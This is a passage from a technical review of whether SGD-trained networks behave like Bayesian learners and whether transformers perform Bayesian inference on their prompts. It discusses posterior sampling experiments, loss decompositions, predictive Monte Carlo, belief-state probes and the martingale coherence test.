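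Real networks violate some of these assumptions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) explains that SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others and depends on the current weights. SGD can also get stuck along a flat direction of the loss where a Bayesian learner would not, and its weights can keep circulating around a solution even after their overall distribution has stopped changing. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) adds that the usual approximation fails to reproduce SGD at the learning rates people use, because it treats SGD's finite steps as continuous motion.

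Hennick and De Baerdemacker accept much of this criticism and try to correct for it. They observed that late in training the weights drift more slowly than they would in ordinary random motion, as if SGD were moving through a porous material. In their model, SGD's long-run distribution near a solution is proportional to exp(−L(w)/D), where D depends on λ, how quickly SGD spreads through the region, and a length scale the researcher chooses. Raising this distribution to the power nD recovers the likelihood in the weight posterior. SGD would then differ from the posterior predictably, by favouring the solutions it can reach easily.

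To test this, they trained many identical networks to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared the share of solutions in each cluster with the share of SGLD samples there. SGD on its own put a larger share in one cluster than SGLD did. After the correction, the two distributions were almost the same, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

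The fit is close, but the evidence is limited. They chose the length scale that best matched the theory to the SGD results, the task was tiny, and SGLD only approximates the posterior. Their theory also assumes that training reaches an approximately steady state, and it does not fully cover optimisers such as Adam.

### Sampling the posterior of an image classifier

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to sample the posterior of a practical network as accurately as they could, however much computation that took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior and uses the full training set at every step. In theory, HMC produces exact samples if it runs for long enough. For a 20-layer image classifier and 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, they ran three separate chains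 on 512 specialised processors and kept 240 samples from each. This took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, compared with 500 passes to train one network with SGD.

They measured accuracy on normal test images and on images corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage. They also measured agreement, the share of images for which a method's top prediction matches that of HMC. (For HMC itself, this compares one chain with the other two.)

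| Method | Accuracy, normal | Agreement, normal | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 70.91% | 86.00% |
| One SGD network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 71.04% | 72.01% |
| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.49% | 91.52% | 76.99% | 79.29% |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 78.80% | 77.99% |

On normal images, the sampled posterior did better than both the single network and the average of 50, and it also came first on a harder image dataset and on film reviews. It did worse only on corrupted images, and even there a single SGD network was about as accurate on average and pulled ahead only when the corruption was severe. This work therefore does not show that SGD generalises better than the Bayesian posterior.

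The row for 50 networks is the most useful for deciding whether SGD samples from the posterior. A single network is at best one draw, and averaging networks improves accuracy whether or not they are posterior draws. But if every SGD run were a draw from the posterior, the average of 50 runs should predict nearly what HMC predicts. On normal images, its predictions were fairly close to HMC's, though not as close as the HMC chains were to one another. On corrupted images, it agreed with HMC on only 79% of predictions and was six percentage points more accurate than HMC. The set-up may explain part of the gap, since 50 draws give a noisier average than 240, and the researchers tuned SGD's weight decay (a penalty on large weights that acts like a prior) separately from HMC's prior.

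The comparison depends on whether HMC sampled the posterior. To check this, Izmailov and colleagues used the R̂ statistic, which compares the variation across all chains with the variation inside each one. A value near 1 means the chains look alike. R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. Most individual weights also passed the check, but R̂ was very large for some, so the chains were covering different parts of weight space.

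This supports a serious objection, which is that a chain could produce varied predictions while spending too little time in the largest regions, where the simplest solutions are. The posterior is a distribution over weights, and a simple function gets a high probability because many weight settings compute it. The chain's samples would therefore overrepresent complex solutions, which tend to generalise badly. If all three chains had this fault, their predictions could still agree, and R̂ would not reveal it.

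Izmailov and colleagues concede that no test can guarantee convergence, but reply that people use the predictions, where they found no evidence of poor mixing. Another reply is that some disagreement between weights is harmless. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function, so two chains could explore equivalent copies of one region and still fail the check on weights. In *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, Kobialka and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a sampler that stays in one area is not inherently at a disadvantage.

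However, *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalyzed the same HMC samples and found differences in the predictions too. One of the three chains was less accurate than the others on every kind of corruption examined, which suggests that the chains had not covered the same range of functions. The objection therefore weakens the results for corrupted images more than those for normal images, where, by the same reasoning, better sampling would only increase the posterior's lead over SGD.

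A weakness on corrupted images would not show that the sampling went wrong either. Bayesian averaging is optimal only when the new data come from the process the model assumes, and the corrupted images do not. Lowering the posterior's temperature made HMC's predictions more robust to noise. That would fit the idea that SGD behaves like a posterior with β above 1, but the table compares SGD only with the ordinary posterior, where β is 1.

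Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks at β = 1 did worse than a single SGD network and needed a lower temperature to do well. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of this effect to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images, and found that the effect disappeared without it. The copies act like extra data but do not fit properly into the likelihood.

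More recent work has used far more computation for sampling. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, found that having many more weights than the data require gives the weight posterior a regular structure that follows the prior.

### Methods that only approximate the posterior

HMC takes too much computation for ordinary use, so people who want a Bayesian neural network use approximations that need less. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?*, tested whether these approximations update as Bayes' rule requires. An exact Bayesian who learns from one batch of data and then another must reach the same posterior as one who saw both at once. The earlier data must keep their full weight, and predictions made at different stages must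 be consistent with one another.

Pituk and colleagues tested four common methods on artificial regression problems and real images. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, SWAG fits a distribution to the weights that SGD passes through late in training, and SGLD is the noisy sampler described above. All four updated inconsistently, forgot old data when new data arrived, and made predictions that were incoherent over time.

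These failures do not count against the weight posterior itself. As *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) points out, each method aims at a coherent Bayesian model, and the approximation introduces the incoherence. (Coherence tests on language models are a separate matter, because the evidence there is the prompt.)

They do weaken a common argument about SGD. SWAG builds its distribution from SGD's path, so SWAG's failure is a reason to doubt that the path traces out a posterior. When researchers use SGLD as the standard of comparison, as Hennick and De Baerdemacker did, a close match shows that SGD resembles SGLD. Whether SGD also resembles the exact posterior depends on how accurate SGLD was for that network.

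Most of the networks in these experiments classify one image, film review or row of measurements at a time. Their input contains no worked examples from which to infer a task, so even a perfect match between P_SGD and P_B on MNIST would give no information about how a transformer uses its prompt. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) is an exception because it applies the free-energy formula to transformers whose prompts contain such examples.

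## Why a single trained network can compute Bayesian predictions

Ordinary training pushes a network towards Bayesian predictions about its prompt, whether or not SGD samples from a weight posterior. This is because, when every training sequence comes from a freshly drawn latent task, the posterior predictive over tasks has a lower expected loss than any other predictor. Ortega and colleagues made this argument in 2019 for networks with memory, and called such data "Bayes-filtered".

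### The predictor with the lowest loss

Among 12,500 training sequences from the two coins, about 1,000 begin with heads, heads, tails. The 0.8 coin produces about 800 of these and the 0.2 coin about 200. The next toss is heads in about 640 of the 800 and 40 of the 200, for a total of about 680 out of 1,000. The posterior predictive probability of heads, 0.68, therefore appears in the training data as a frequency.

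The same holds for any context c. Let B(b | c) be the posterior predictive probability that the next token is b:

B(b | c) = Σ_θ p(θ | c) p(b | c, θ).

If someone draws a task, generates a sequence from it and then throws the task away, b follows c in exactly this proportion. A network that gives b the probability q(b | c) has a loss of −log q(b | c) whenever b occurs, so its average loss after c is

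−Σ_b B(b | c) log q(b | c).

Adding and subtracting the same quantity, Σ_b B(b | c) log B(b | c), turns this into

−Σ_b B(b | c) log B(b | c) + Σ_b B(b | c) log [B(b | c) / q(b | c)].

The sum on the left is the loss of the posterior predictive, which does not depend on the network. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's prediction. Its negative, Σ_b B ln(q/B), is at most Σ_b (q − B) = 1 − 1 = 0, because ln x is at most x − 1. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it equals 0 only if q and B agree on every token.

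Averaging over all the contexts that training produces gives

expected loss of the network = expected loss of the posterior predictive + average KL divergence.

The posterior predictive is therefore the unique best predictor on those contexts. The coin example confirms this for the context heads, heads, tails. (With logarithms to base 2, the losses are in bits.)

| Predicted probability of heads | How a predictor could arrive at it | Expected loss | Excess |
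|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | average over both coins | 0.904 | 0 |
| 0.6 | uniform prior over biases | 0.924 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | choose the more probable coin and use its bias | 0.962 | 0.058 |

Choosing the more probable coin is worse here than averaging under the wrong prior, because it ignores the one-in-five chance that the other coin is in use.

The decomposition concerns an average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs in training. A network's average loss could be only 0.01 bits above the minimum even if its KL divergence were 10 bits on contexts that make up a thousandth of the data. A low average loss therefore guarantees little about the network's predictions on unusual prompts.

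### What the proof does not need

The derivation depends on the weights only through the network's predictions, q, and uses no prior or posterior over the weights. As with prior-data fitted networks, SGD only needs to reach a low loss, so the result would still hold if SGD turned out to be a poor sampler from the weight posterior.

The proof also does not show how the network computes its predictions. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, following the theoretical work by Ortega and colleagues. They trained agents on prediction tasks and on bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones and had a similar computational structure, meaning that one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other. Mikulik and colleagues also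 showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of this training, so training does not change an agent that is already optimal.

### When the conditions fail

A real network matches the posterior predictive only if the tasks are fresh, the network has enough capacity and training data, and the optimisation succeeds.

If a single coin produced every training sequence, the best predictor would output that coin's bias from the first toss. Training would store the bias in the weights, and the context would add nothing. If each sequence instead uses a coin drawn at random from a fixed list of 100, the decomposition still holds, with the list as the task prior. The best predictor then infers from the tosses which of the 100 coins produced them, and may do badly on a coin that is not on the list. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian prediction to break down when the training data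 are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, because training then has no fixed Bayesian predictor as its target.

A network's capacity includes its memory. If a network could see only the latest toss, its best prediction for heads after heads, heads, tails would be 0.32, the correct posterior predictive given that toss alone, instead of 0.68. Transformers can read the whole context but have a limited number of layers to process it. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, prove that suitable weights let a simplified transformer compute the posterior predictive mean and variance of a Gaussian process, with an error that falls exponentially as the number of layers grows. Training still has to find these weights. In their experiments, models without normalised attention failed on contexts longer than those in training, while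 models with it remained stable.

A shortage of data causes a different problem. After 20 tosses there are about a million possible contexts, and 10,000 training sequences can contain at most 1% of them. A large network could reach a very low training loss by memorising what followed each context in the training data. The training loss would then be a poor estimate of the expected loss, and the decomposition would not determine the network's predictions in new contexts. Those predictions would depend on which of the many low-loss weight settings training reached, which is a question about inference over weights.

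SGD can also stall before it reaches the lowest loss. The excess loss then equals the average KL divergence from the posterior predictive, but it is not enough to determine what the network is computing instead.

### Hidden concepts in text

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that ordinary text is structured as if a latent task had been drawn for each document, because a document tends to keep to one subject and format. In their model, each document has a hidden *concept*, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. To continue a document well, a network has to infer the document's concept from the tokens so far.

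A prompt made of worked examples does not look like one of these documents. A biography might go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but the prompt about Einstein and Gandhi goes from one person's nationality to the next person's name. Documents rarely contain that step, so the decomposition alone does not guarantee anything about the network's predictions on such prompts. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the network reproduces the training distribution exactly, even for rare sequences. They then had to work out what that distribution predicts after such a prompt.

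The proof compares the prompt's true concept with every other concept. After n examples, the ratio of another concept's posterior probability to the true concept's has changed by a factor of exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. The tokens in each example provide evidence for the true concept, but the unnatural joins between examples introduce error. If the evidence outweighs the error for every other concept, r is negative and the factor approaches zero as n grows. With enough examples, the predictor's most probable answer is then the one most probable under the true concept, and the predictor reaches the lowest possible error rate. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

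To test this, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents, about ten million tokens in total, from five concepts and trained transformers and LSTMs on them. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with their length. When they trained a transformer on documents from one concept, additional examples did not help, as expected from the condition of fresh tasks. In-context learning also failed for concepts that were absent from training. This is consistent with a prior that gives new concepts zero probability, which Bayes' rule can never raise.

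One comparison shows how much the assumption of an exact fit matters. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 81% of the prompts correctly, while an LSTM had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. The loss is an average over ordinary documents, so two networks with nearly the same loss can perform very differently on unusual prompts.

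### One cost within a sequence, another across sequences

Feder and Urbanke separate two sources of prediction error in a trained transformer, each belonging to a different inference. The first arises within a sequence, where even the exact Bayesian predictor does worse than someone who knows the task, because it has to learn the task from the tokens. The second arises across sequences, because training has to find that Bayesian predictor.

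The 0.8 coin produces heads, heads, tails with probability 0.128. The Bayesian predictor, which does not know the coin, gives this sequence a probability of 0.08, so its total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the coin by log₂(0.128/0.08), or about 0.7 bits. This extra loss can never exceed 1 bit, however long the sequence, because the Bayesian predictor always gives a sequence at least half the probability that the right coin gives it. With m equally probable tasks, the limit is log₂ m bits. When the task consists of k continuous numbers, the extra loss after t tokens is about (k/2) log₂ t bits plus a constant. For a coin with an unknown bias between 0 and 1, that is 4 bits plus a constant after 256 tosses. Further training cannot reduce the extra loss, because it comes from uncertainty about the task.

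To account for the excess loss across sequences, Feder and Urbanke treat an architecture with random initial weights as a prior over predictors. This is the same idea as P(f), the probability that random weights compute the function f, in the experiments on image classifiers. Take the negative logarithm of the probability that random weights produce something close to the Bayesian predictor. With N training sequences of n tokens each, the excess loss per token is roughly that quantity divided by N × n, so it shrinks as the training data grow.

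If random weights had a one in 2^1,000,000 chance of landing close to the Bayesian predictor, the total extra loss would be a million bits. That is about 0.4 bits per token over 10,000 sequences of 256 tokens, and 0.003 bits per token over the 1.28 million sequences that Feder and Urbanke used for their coins.

This part of the theory concerns inference over weights, so the doubts about SGD as a Bayesian learner apply to it. No one can compute the relevant probability for a transformer, but Feder and Urbanke offer an indirect check. If the architecture can represent the Bayesian predictor, the excess loss should fall in inverse proportion to the number of training sequences; otherwise it should stop falling. On a source whose structure the network had to work out afresh for each sequence, doubling the training data cut an eight-layer model's excess loss from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, while quadrupling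 it cut a two-layer model's excess loss only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. The two-layer result looks like a limit on capacity. The eight-layer result is close to the predicted halving, but two measurements cannot establish how the loss scales with data, and the learning rate was also falling during that part of training.

### A theorem for a finite number of training prompts

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) divides the error in a similar way for regression. Each prompt in the paper has a task type, such as linear regression, and a particular function f of that type. The prompt contains up to p examples, each with an input and a noisy value of f, followed by a new input at which the network must predict f.

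They use squared error instead of the logarithmic loss, so the best prediction is the mean of f under the task posterior. Call this mean M_B, and let M be any other prediction. Then

expected error of M = average of (M − M_B)² + average posterior variance of f.

There is no cross term because M_B is the mean of f given the context. Wakayama and Suzuki call the first term on the right the *Bayes gap*. The posterior variance is the Bayes predictor's own error, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it.

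This identity holds for every bounded predictor, including very bad ones, so it cannot show that a network is Bayesian. Squared error also makes the target less informative, because the target is only a mean. Aswadi and colleagues give an example in which two priors lead to the same mean prediction, although one predictive distribution has a single peak and the other has two. Even if a network matched M_B perfectly, we could not tell which of those priors it reflected.

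The main theorem is a bound on the Bayes gap after training. It applies to a simplified transformer that pays equal attention to every example. This loses nothing here, because the order of the examples carries no information. For a network with m learned features and N training prompts, the expected gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of input features plus one, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the Bayes prediction changes when the examples change. The term m^(−2α/d) reflects limited capacity and shrinks as the network gets larger. The terms with N in the denominator reflect limited training data.

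The theorem assumes that the inputs and functions are bounded, that the examples are independent given f, and that the Bayes prediction is smooth. It also assumes that optimisation succeeds, meaning that the trained weights have the lowest training loss of any weights the network allows. It does not involve a posterior over the transformer's weights.

Another theorem shows that if each new example favours the true task type on average, the posterior variance after k examples is at most the error that the best method for that type can guarantee, plus a term that falls exponentially with k. A few examples are then enough to identify the type, and most of the remaining error comes from learning the particular function.

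Wakayama and Suzuki prove a narrower result than their title suggests. Under these assumptions, a simplified transformer's predictions approach the Bayesian ones on average, for prompts from the training distribution. They also show that if the inputs in the prompts shift after training, the Bayes gap changes by at most an amount proportional to the shift.

Their experiments used a 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer, to which the bound does not apply. The tasks had five input features and were of two types, linear and nonlinear. The Bayes gap generally fell as the number or length of the training prompts increased. A formula with the theorem's combination of N and p accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, whereas formulas with N or p alone accounted for 3% and 2%, though the combined formula has one more adjustable number. Wakayama and Suzuki take this as support for the general shape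 of the bound, but not for its exact exponents.

They then trained the transformer on 12.8 million prompts. Its error closely followed that of the Bayes predictor, and after three or four examples it was close to the error of a Bayes predictor that knows the task type. A harder version had three types. These are the mean squared errors at the lowest noise level:

| Examples in the prompt | Transformer | Bayes, type unknown | Bayes, type known |
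|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

After one example, most of the transformer's error comes from uncertainty about the type, which also affects the Bayes predictor. After five examples, all the errors are small, but the transformer's is 43% higher than the Bayes predictor's and 12 times that of the predictor that is given the type. The transformer therefore comes close to Bayesian prediction in absolute terms, but the relative gap grows as the task becomes clear.

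### Training on each example only once

Large language models are often trained for one *epoch*, meaning a single pass through the training data. Aitchison (2024) argues in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* that one-epoch training by maximum likelihood, meaning ordinary training on the logarithmic loss, optimises the same objective as Bayesian inference over weights. If so, explicitly Bayesian methods should not make such a model better calibrated or less prone to overfitting.

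When training makes repeated passes over a finite dataset in which each input has one observed label, a network minimises its training loss by giving every observed label a probability of 1. This leaves no uncertainty at the training inputs, which is a form of overfitting. A better objective would be the expected loss on new data from the process that generated the training set, but the parameters of that process, θ*, are unknown. A Bayesian therefore averages the expected loss over the posterior for θ*, and the posterior predictive is the predictor that minimises this average. In a Bayesian neural network, θ* is a setting of the weights, so the posterior predictive is an average of the predictions of different networks.

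During the first epoch, each batch is a fresh sample from the true process, independent of the current weights, so its gradient is on average the gradient of the expected loss on new data. SGD with small enough steps therefore moves towards a minimum of that loss, possibly a local one, without computing a posterior. In a second epoch, the batch gradient no longer has this property, because the weights already depend on the examples in the batch.

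Two methods with the same objective can still reach different answers. The Bayesian predictor averages over every value of θ* that is still plausible given the data. SGD follows the loss under the one true value, but stops when the data run out. With only ten examples, one epoch may leave a network close to its initial weights. Aitchison limits the claim to settings with plenty of data, and cites GPT-4's good calibration after pretraining. He still expects Bayesian methods to be useful where training needs several epochs.

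In the coin example, θ* would describe what all the training sequences have in common, such as the share that come from the 0.8 coin. Suppose a learner estimates that share from sequences long enough to identify their coins almost perfectly. After 25 sequences, the standard error is ten percentage points. After seeing heads, heads, tails, a learner who put the share at 60% instead of 50% would give heads a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.68. After 10,000 sequences, the standard error is half a percentage point, and an error of that size changes the prediction by only 0.002.

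As Aitchison argues, averaging over the remaining uncertainty about the training process then makes almost no difference. But the prediction stays close to 0.68 because three tosses are not enough to determine which coin is in use.

The one-epoch argument therefore narrows the practical difference between averaging over a weight posterior and using one trained network. Given enough capacity and successful optimisation, both approach the posterior predictive over tasks as fresh sequences accumulate. The two inferences are still distinct, because uncertainty about the task remains after uncertainty about the best predictor has almost gone. The argument relies only on the gradients being right on average, so it has no bearing on whether SGD reaches different weight settings as often as the weight posterior would suggest.

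## Testing whether a trained network does Bayesian inference on its prompt

Real networks only approach the posterior predictive over tasks, so researchers have to measure how close each one comes. If they generated the training data, they know the task prior and can calculate what the network should predict. They can also look for the task posterior in the sequences the network generates or in its activations. Nobody knows the task prior of a deployed language model, so most tests of those models check whether the predictions are consistent with one another.

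### Comparing predictions with a reference predictor

Feder and Urbanke measured, in bits, the gap between transformers and exact Bayesian predictors. The transformers had two to eight layers and at most 26 million parameters, and were trained on coin tosses or on Markov chains with up to 64 symbols. The Bayesian predictors start from the training prior, but like the transformers they must infer the parameters of each new sequence from its tokens.

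For coins, they trained one two-layer model with the two-coin prior and another with the uniform prior, then tested both on sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. The two-coin prior should help there because it leaves only two biases to choose between. Over 256 predictions, it saved the transformer a total of 2.293 bits and the exact Bayesian predictor 2.290 bits, each with a standard error of 0.015 bits.

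A harder source had 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. The table linking symbols to pairs was different in every sequence, so a predictor had to infer the pairs from the tokens. After 1,024 tokens, exact Bayesian prediction had an excess loss of 0.038 bits per token, measured against a predictor that knew the source. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs had an excess loss of 0.124 bits. Two-layer transformers had excess losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, no better than the predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits in both runs.

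These test sequences came from the training distribution, where training pushes a network towards the reference predictor. A match is more informative on sequences that never occur in training, because the training loss doesn't require it there. Feder and Urbanke tested transformers on such sequences after training them on an alphabet of 64 symbols. A fixed table assigned each symbol a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and each number in the pair followed its own Markov chain. For the test, they swapped the symbols for one another, using the same shuffle throughout a sequence, so that the two numbers given by the original table no longer changed independently.

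The training prior gives such a source zero probability. The Bayesian predictor therefore goes on fitting two separate chains however long the sequence is, and its extra loss per token approaches

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V).

U and V are the two numbers in the current symbol, and U′ and V′ are the numbers in the next one. H is entropy, the lowest average loss a predictor with the given information could reach. The difference is the information that two separate chains cannot use.

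In the setting with the most predictable chains, this limit was 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor had an extra loss of 2.299 bits, slightly above the limit because it was still learning the chains. The two-layer transformer's extra loss was 2.309 bits, almost exactly the amount predicted. A network that adapted to the shuffle would have predicted better but matched the Bayesian predictor less closely. The match was looser after only 32 tokens, when the two-layer model differed from the Bayesian predictor by 0.209 bits and four-layer models differed by 0.062 bits.

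In another test, the source switched to new transition probabilities after 256 tokens. Changing both chains should increase a Bayesian predictor's loss twice as much as changing one. For the transformer, the predicted increase was 0.345 bits per token, and the measured increase was 0.350. This is weaker evidence, because any predictor that treats the two numbers separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling.

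Feder and Urbanke also measured how much the transformers gained from the order of earlier tokens. When a symbol repeats, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it before. They compared a transformer trained on ordered sequences with one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn only how often each symbol occurs. After 64 tokens from one source, the transformer gained 0.263 bits from the order, and the exact Bayesian predictor gained 0.262 bits.

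They caution that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". For example, if the prior over a coin's bias is uniform, a network could compute the posterior predictive by counting heads and tails, without representing a distribution over biases.

With real data, researchers must assume a prior to calculate a reference prediction. Kang and colleagues compared a prior-data fitted network with a Gaussian process on house prices in Sacramento. The network's mean prediction and its 5% and 95% quantiles were close to those of the Gaussian process, except in areas with no nearby houses in the context. The prior influences predictions most in those areas, so agreement elsewhere gives limited information about which prior the network learned.

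### Recovering the prior and posterior from generated sequences

In Aswadi and colleagues' example of two priors with the same mean prediction, the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise, where the regression coefficients w₁ and w₂ are unknown. The only observation so far is an output of 1 for the input (1, 1), so the coefficients add up to about 1. Under a Gaussian prior, both are most probably about 0.5. A "spike-and-slab" prior gives each coefficient a good chance of being zero, so one is probably about 1 and the other about 0, with no evidence about which is which.

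Both priors give a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5) and an average prediction of 0 for the new input (1, −1). But the output will probably be near 0 under the Gaussian prior and near 1 or −1 under the spike-and-slab prior. For coins and urns, even comparing the full next-token distributions may not distinguish two priors, because those distributions depend only on the posterior mean.

Aswadi and colleagues instead recover the prior and posterior with a procedure called *predictive Monte Carlo*, which needs only the network's ability to generate sequences:

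1. Give the network a prompt, which may be empty.
2. Draw the next token at random from the network's predicted probabilities, add it to the sequence, and repeat this, usually for hundreds of tokens.
3. Estimate the latent task from the completed sequence. For a coin, the estimate is the share of heads.
4. Start again from the same prompt, many times over. The estimates are approximate draws from the network's task posterior, or from its task prior if the prompt was empty.

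The procedure works because the network uses the tosses it generates as evidence about the coin. If the first few are heads, the network predicts more heads, and the sequence drifts towards a higher share of heads. Each sequence eventually settles at some share, and the spread of these shares reflects how uncertain the network was about the coin.

A transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases generated 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each from a prompt of 5 heads and 27 tails. The shares of heads in these continuations closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of about 0.18 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. A transformer with the two-coin prior would give nearly the same prediction for the next toss, but almost all its continuations would have a share of heads close to 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the procedure would tell the two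 priors apart.

Aswadi and colleagues then tested two-layer transformers on three families of tasks: urns with 12 colours, regressions with eight coefficients, and Markov chains with ten states. Each transformer trained on fresh sequences from a fixed list of tasks. With lists of eight urns, eight regressions or four Markov chains, the recovered priors matched the lists. When the prompt came from a task on the list, the recovered posterior matched the exact one too. The match was looser for Markov chains, where the latent task has 90 free parameters. (With longer lists, the recovered posteriors moved towards the exact posterior for the wider distribution that supplied the tasks.)

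Prompts from tasks outside the list gave similar results for urns and Markov chains. For regression, though, the recovered posterior matched neither the exact posterior for the list nor the one for the wider distribution. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that either the transformer really departs from both posteriors on unfamiliar prompts or the procedure is not valid for it, but they do not know which.

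Its validity depends on *exchangeability*. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering the outcomes never changes its probability. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a latent task and then generated every outcome independently from it. The long-run frequencies then reveal the task. Markov chains need a related theorem, which assumes that a sequence's probability depends only on its first state and how often each transition occurs.

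The training sequences satisfy these conditions by construction. A trained transformer only approximates them, and its errors may build up as it reads more of its own output. Weaker conditions would also make the procedure valid, but Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of them for their transformers. They report that checks of TabPFN have found violations of two of the conditions, and that checks of a third have been inconclusive because they need too many simulated sequences.

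If the recovered distribution agrees with a known posterior, that is evidence that the procedure worked. Whether it worked is hardest to judge when nobody knows the network's prior, which is also when the procedure would be most useful.

### Looking for a posterior in the activations

A network could produce the right predictions and continuations in many ways, so some researchers examine its internal activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences generated by hidden Markov models. The latent variable is the current hidden state, which changes along the sequence. The posterior over this state, given the tokens so far, is called the *belief state*.

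One of their examples is a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point. After 0, 1, the next token must be the random bit, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After 1, 0, either token could have been the random bit, so the next token is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if the next token is 1, the token after it is certainly 0 if the context was 0, 1, and random if the context was 1, 0. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose information it needs to predict the following token.

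Shai and colleagues therefore expected to find the whole belief state in the activations. They first tested a process with three hidden states, whose belief states can be drawn as points in a triangle, where they form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations at each position to the exact belief state for that context, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

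A map with that many inputs might produce a convincing picture by chance, so they ran controls. Fitting the map on 20% of the data and testing it on the other 80% gave similar errors. When they shuffled which belief state went with which context, the fractal disappeared and the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle. The pattern also became clearer as training went on.

The second process, RRXOR, produces two random bits followed by a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give identical next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues found that distances between contexts in the transformer's representation correlated closely with distances between their exact belief states (R² = 0.95), and much more weakly with differences in their next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore carried information about the belief state beyond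 the next token. No single layer held all of this information, and the map worked only when they combined the activations of every layer.

These processes were small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A linear map also shows only that the information is present, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the transformer uses it to carry out Bayesian updates. Failing to find a linear map would not be conclusive either, because a hand-built transformer solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

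Shai and colleagues cite a follow-up project that found the same geometry in recurrent networks. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) gave strings of zeros and ones to Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, and both read and changed its activations. A linear map could recover the number of ones and the length of the string from these activations almost perfectly.

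They then took pairs of prompts with different counts and copied a small part of the activations from one prompt into the other. A score of 1 means that the copied part shifted the output all the way to what the prompt it came from would have produced, and 0 means it had no effect. The part that carried the counts scored 0.88 in one layer, while randomly chosen parts of the same size scored about −0.05.

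Qwen2.5-7B therefore uses the counts when it predicts. This does not show that it computes a posterior from them, because any sensible predictor for coin tosses would use the counts, including one that outputs the observed frequency of ones.

### The martingale test for language models

A coherence test avoids the need for a known task prior by checking a property that every Bayesian predictor of a certain kind must have. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the *martingale property*. Given n observations, the predicted probability that the next one has the value z must equal the predicted probability that an observation k steps ahead has that value:

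p(Z_{n+1} = z | z_1, …, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | z_1, …, z_n).

In the two-coin example, the prediction for heads after heads, heads, tails is 0.68. Suppose the predictor generates the next toss itself. It generates heads with probability 0.68, which raises its prediction to 0.765, and tails with probability 0.32, which lowers it to 0.5. The average prediction is still 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68. If heads had raised the prediction to 0.9, the average would have been 0.77, and the predictor would have become more confident of heads, on average, without any new evidence.

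Falck and colleagues explain why this matters with a drug trial of 100 patients, 50 of whom have reported their results. If researchers filled in the other 50 with a language model that violated the property, the answer could depend on which patient the model filled in first.

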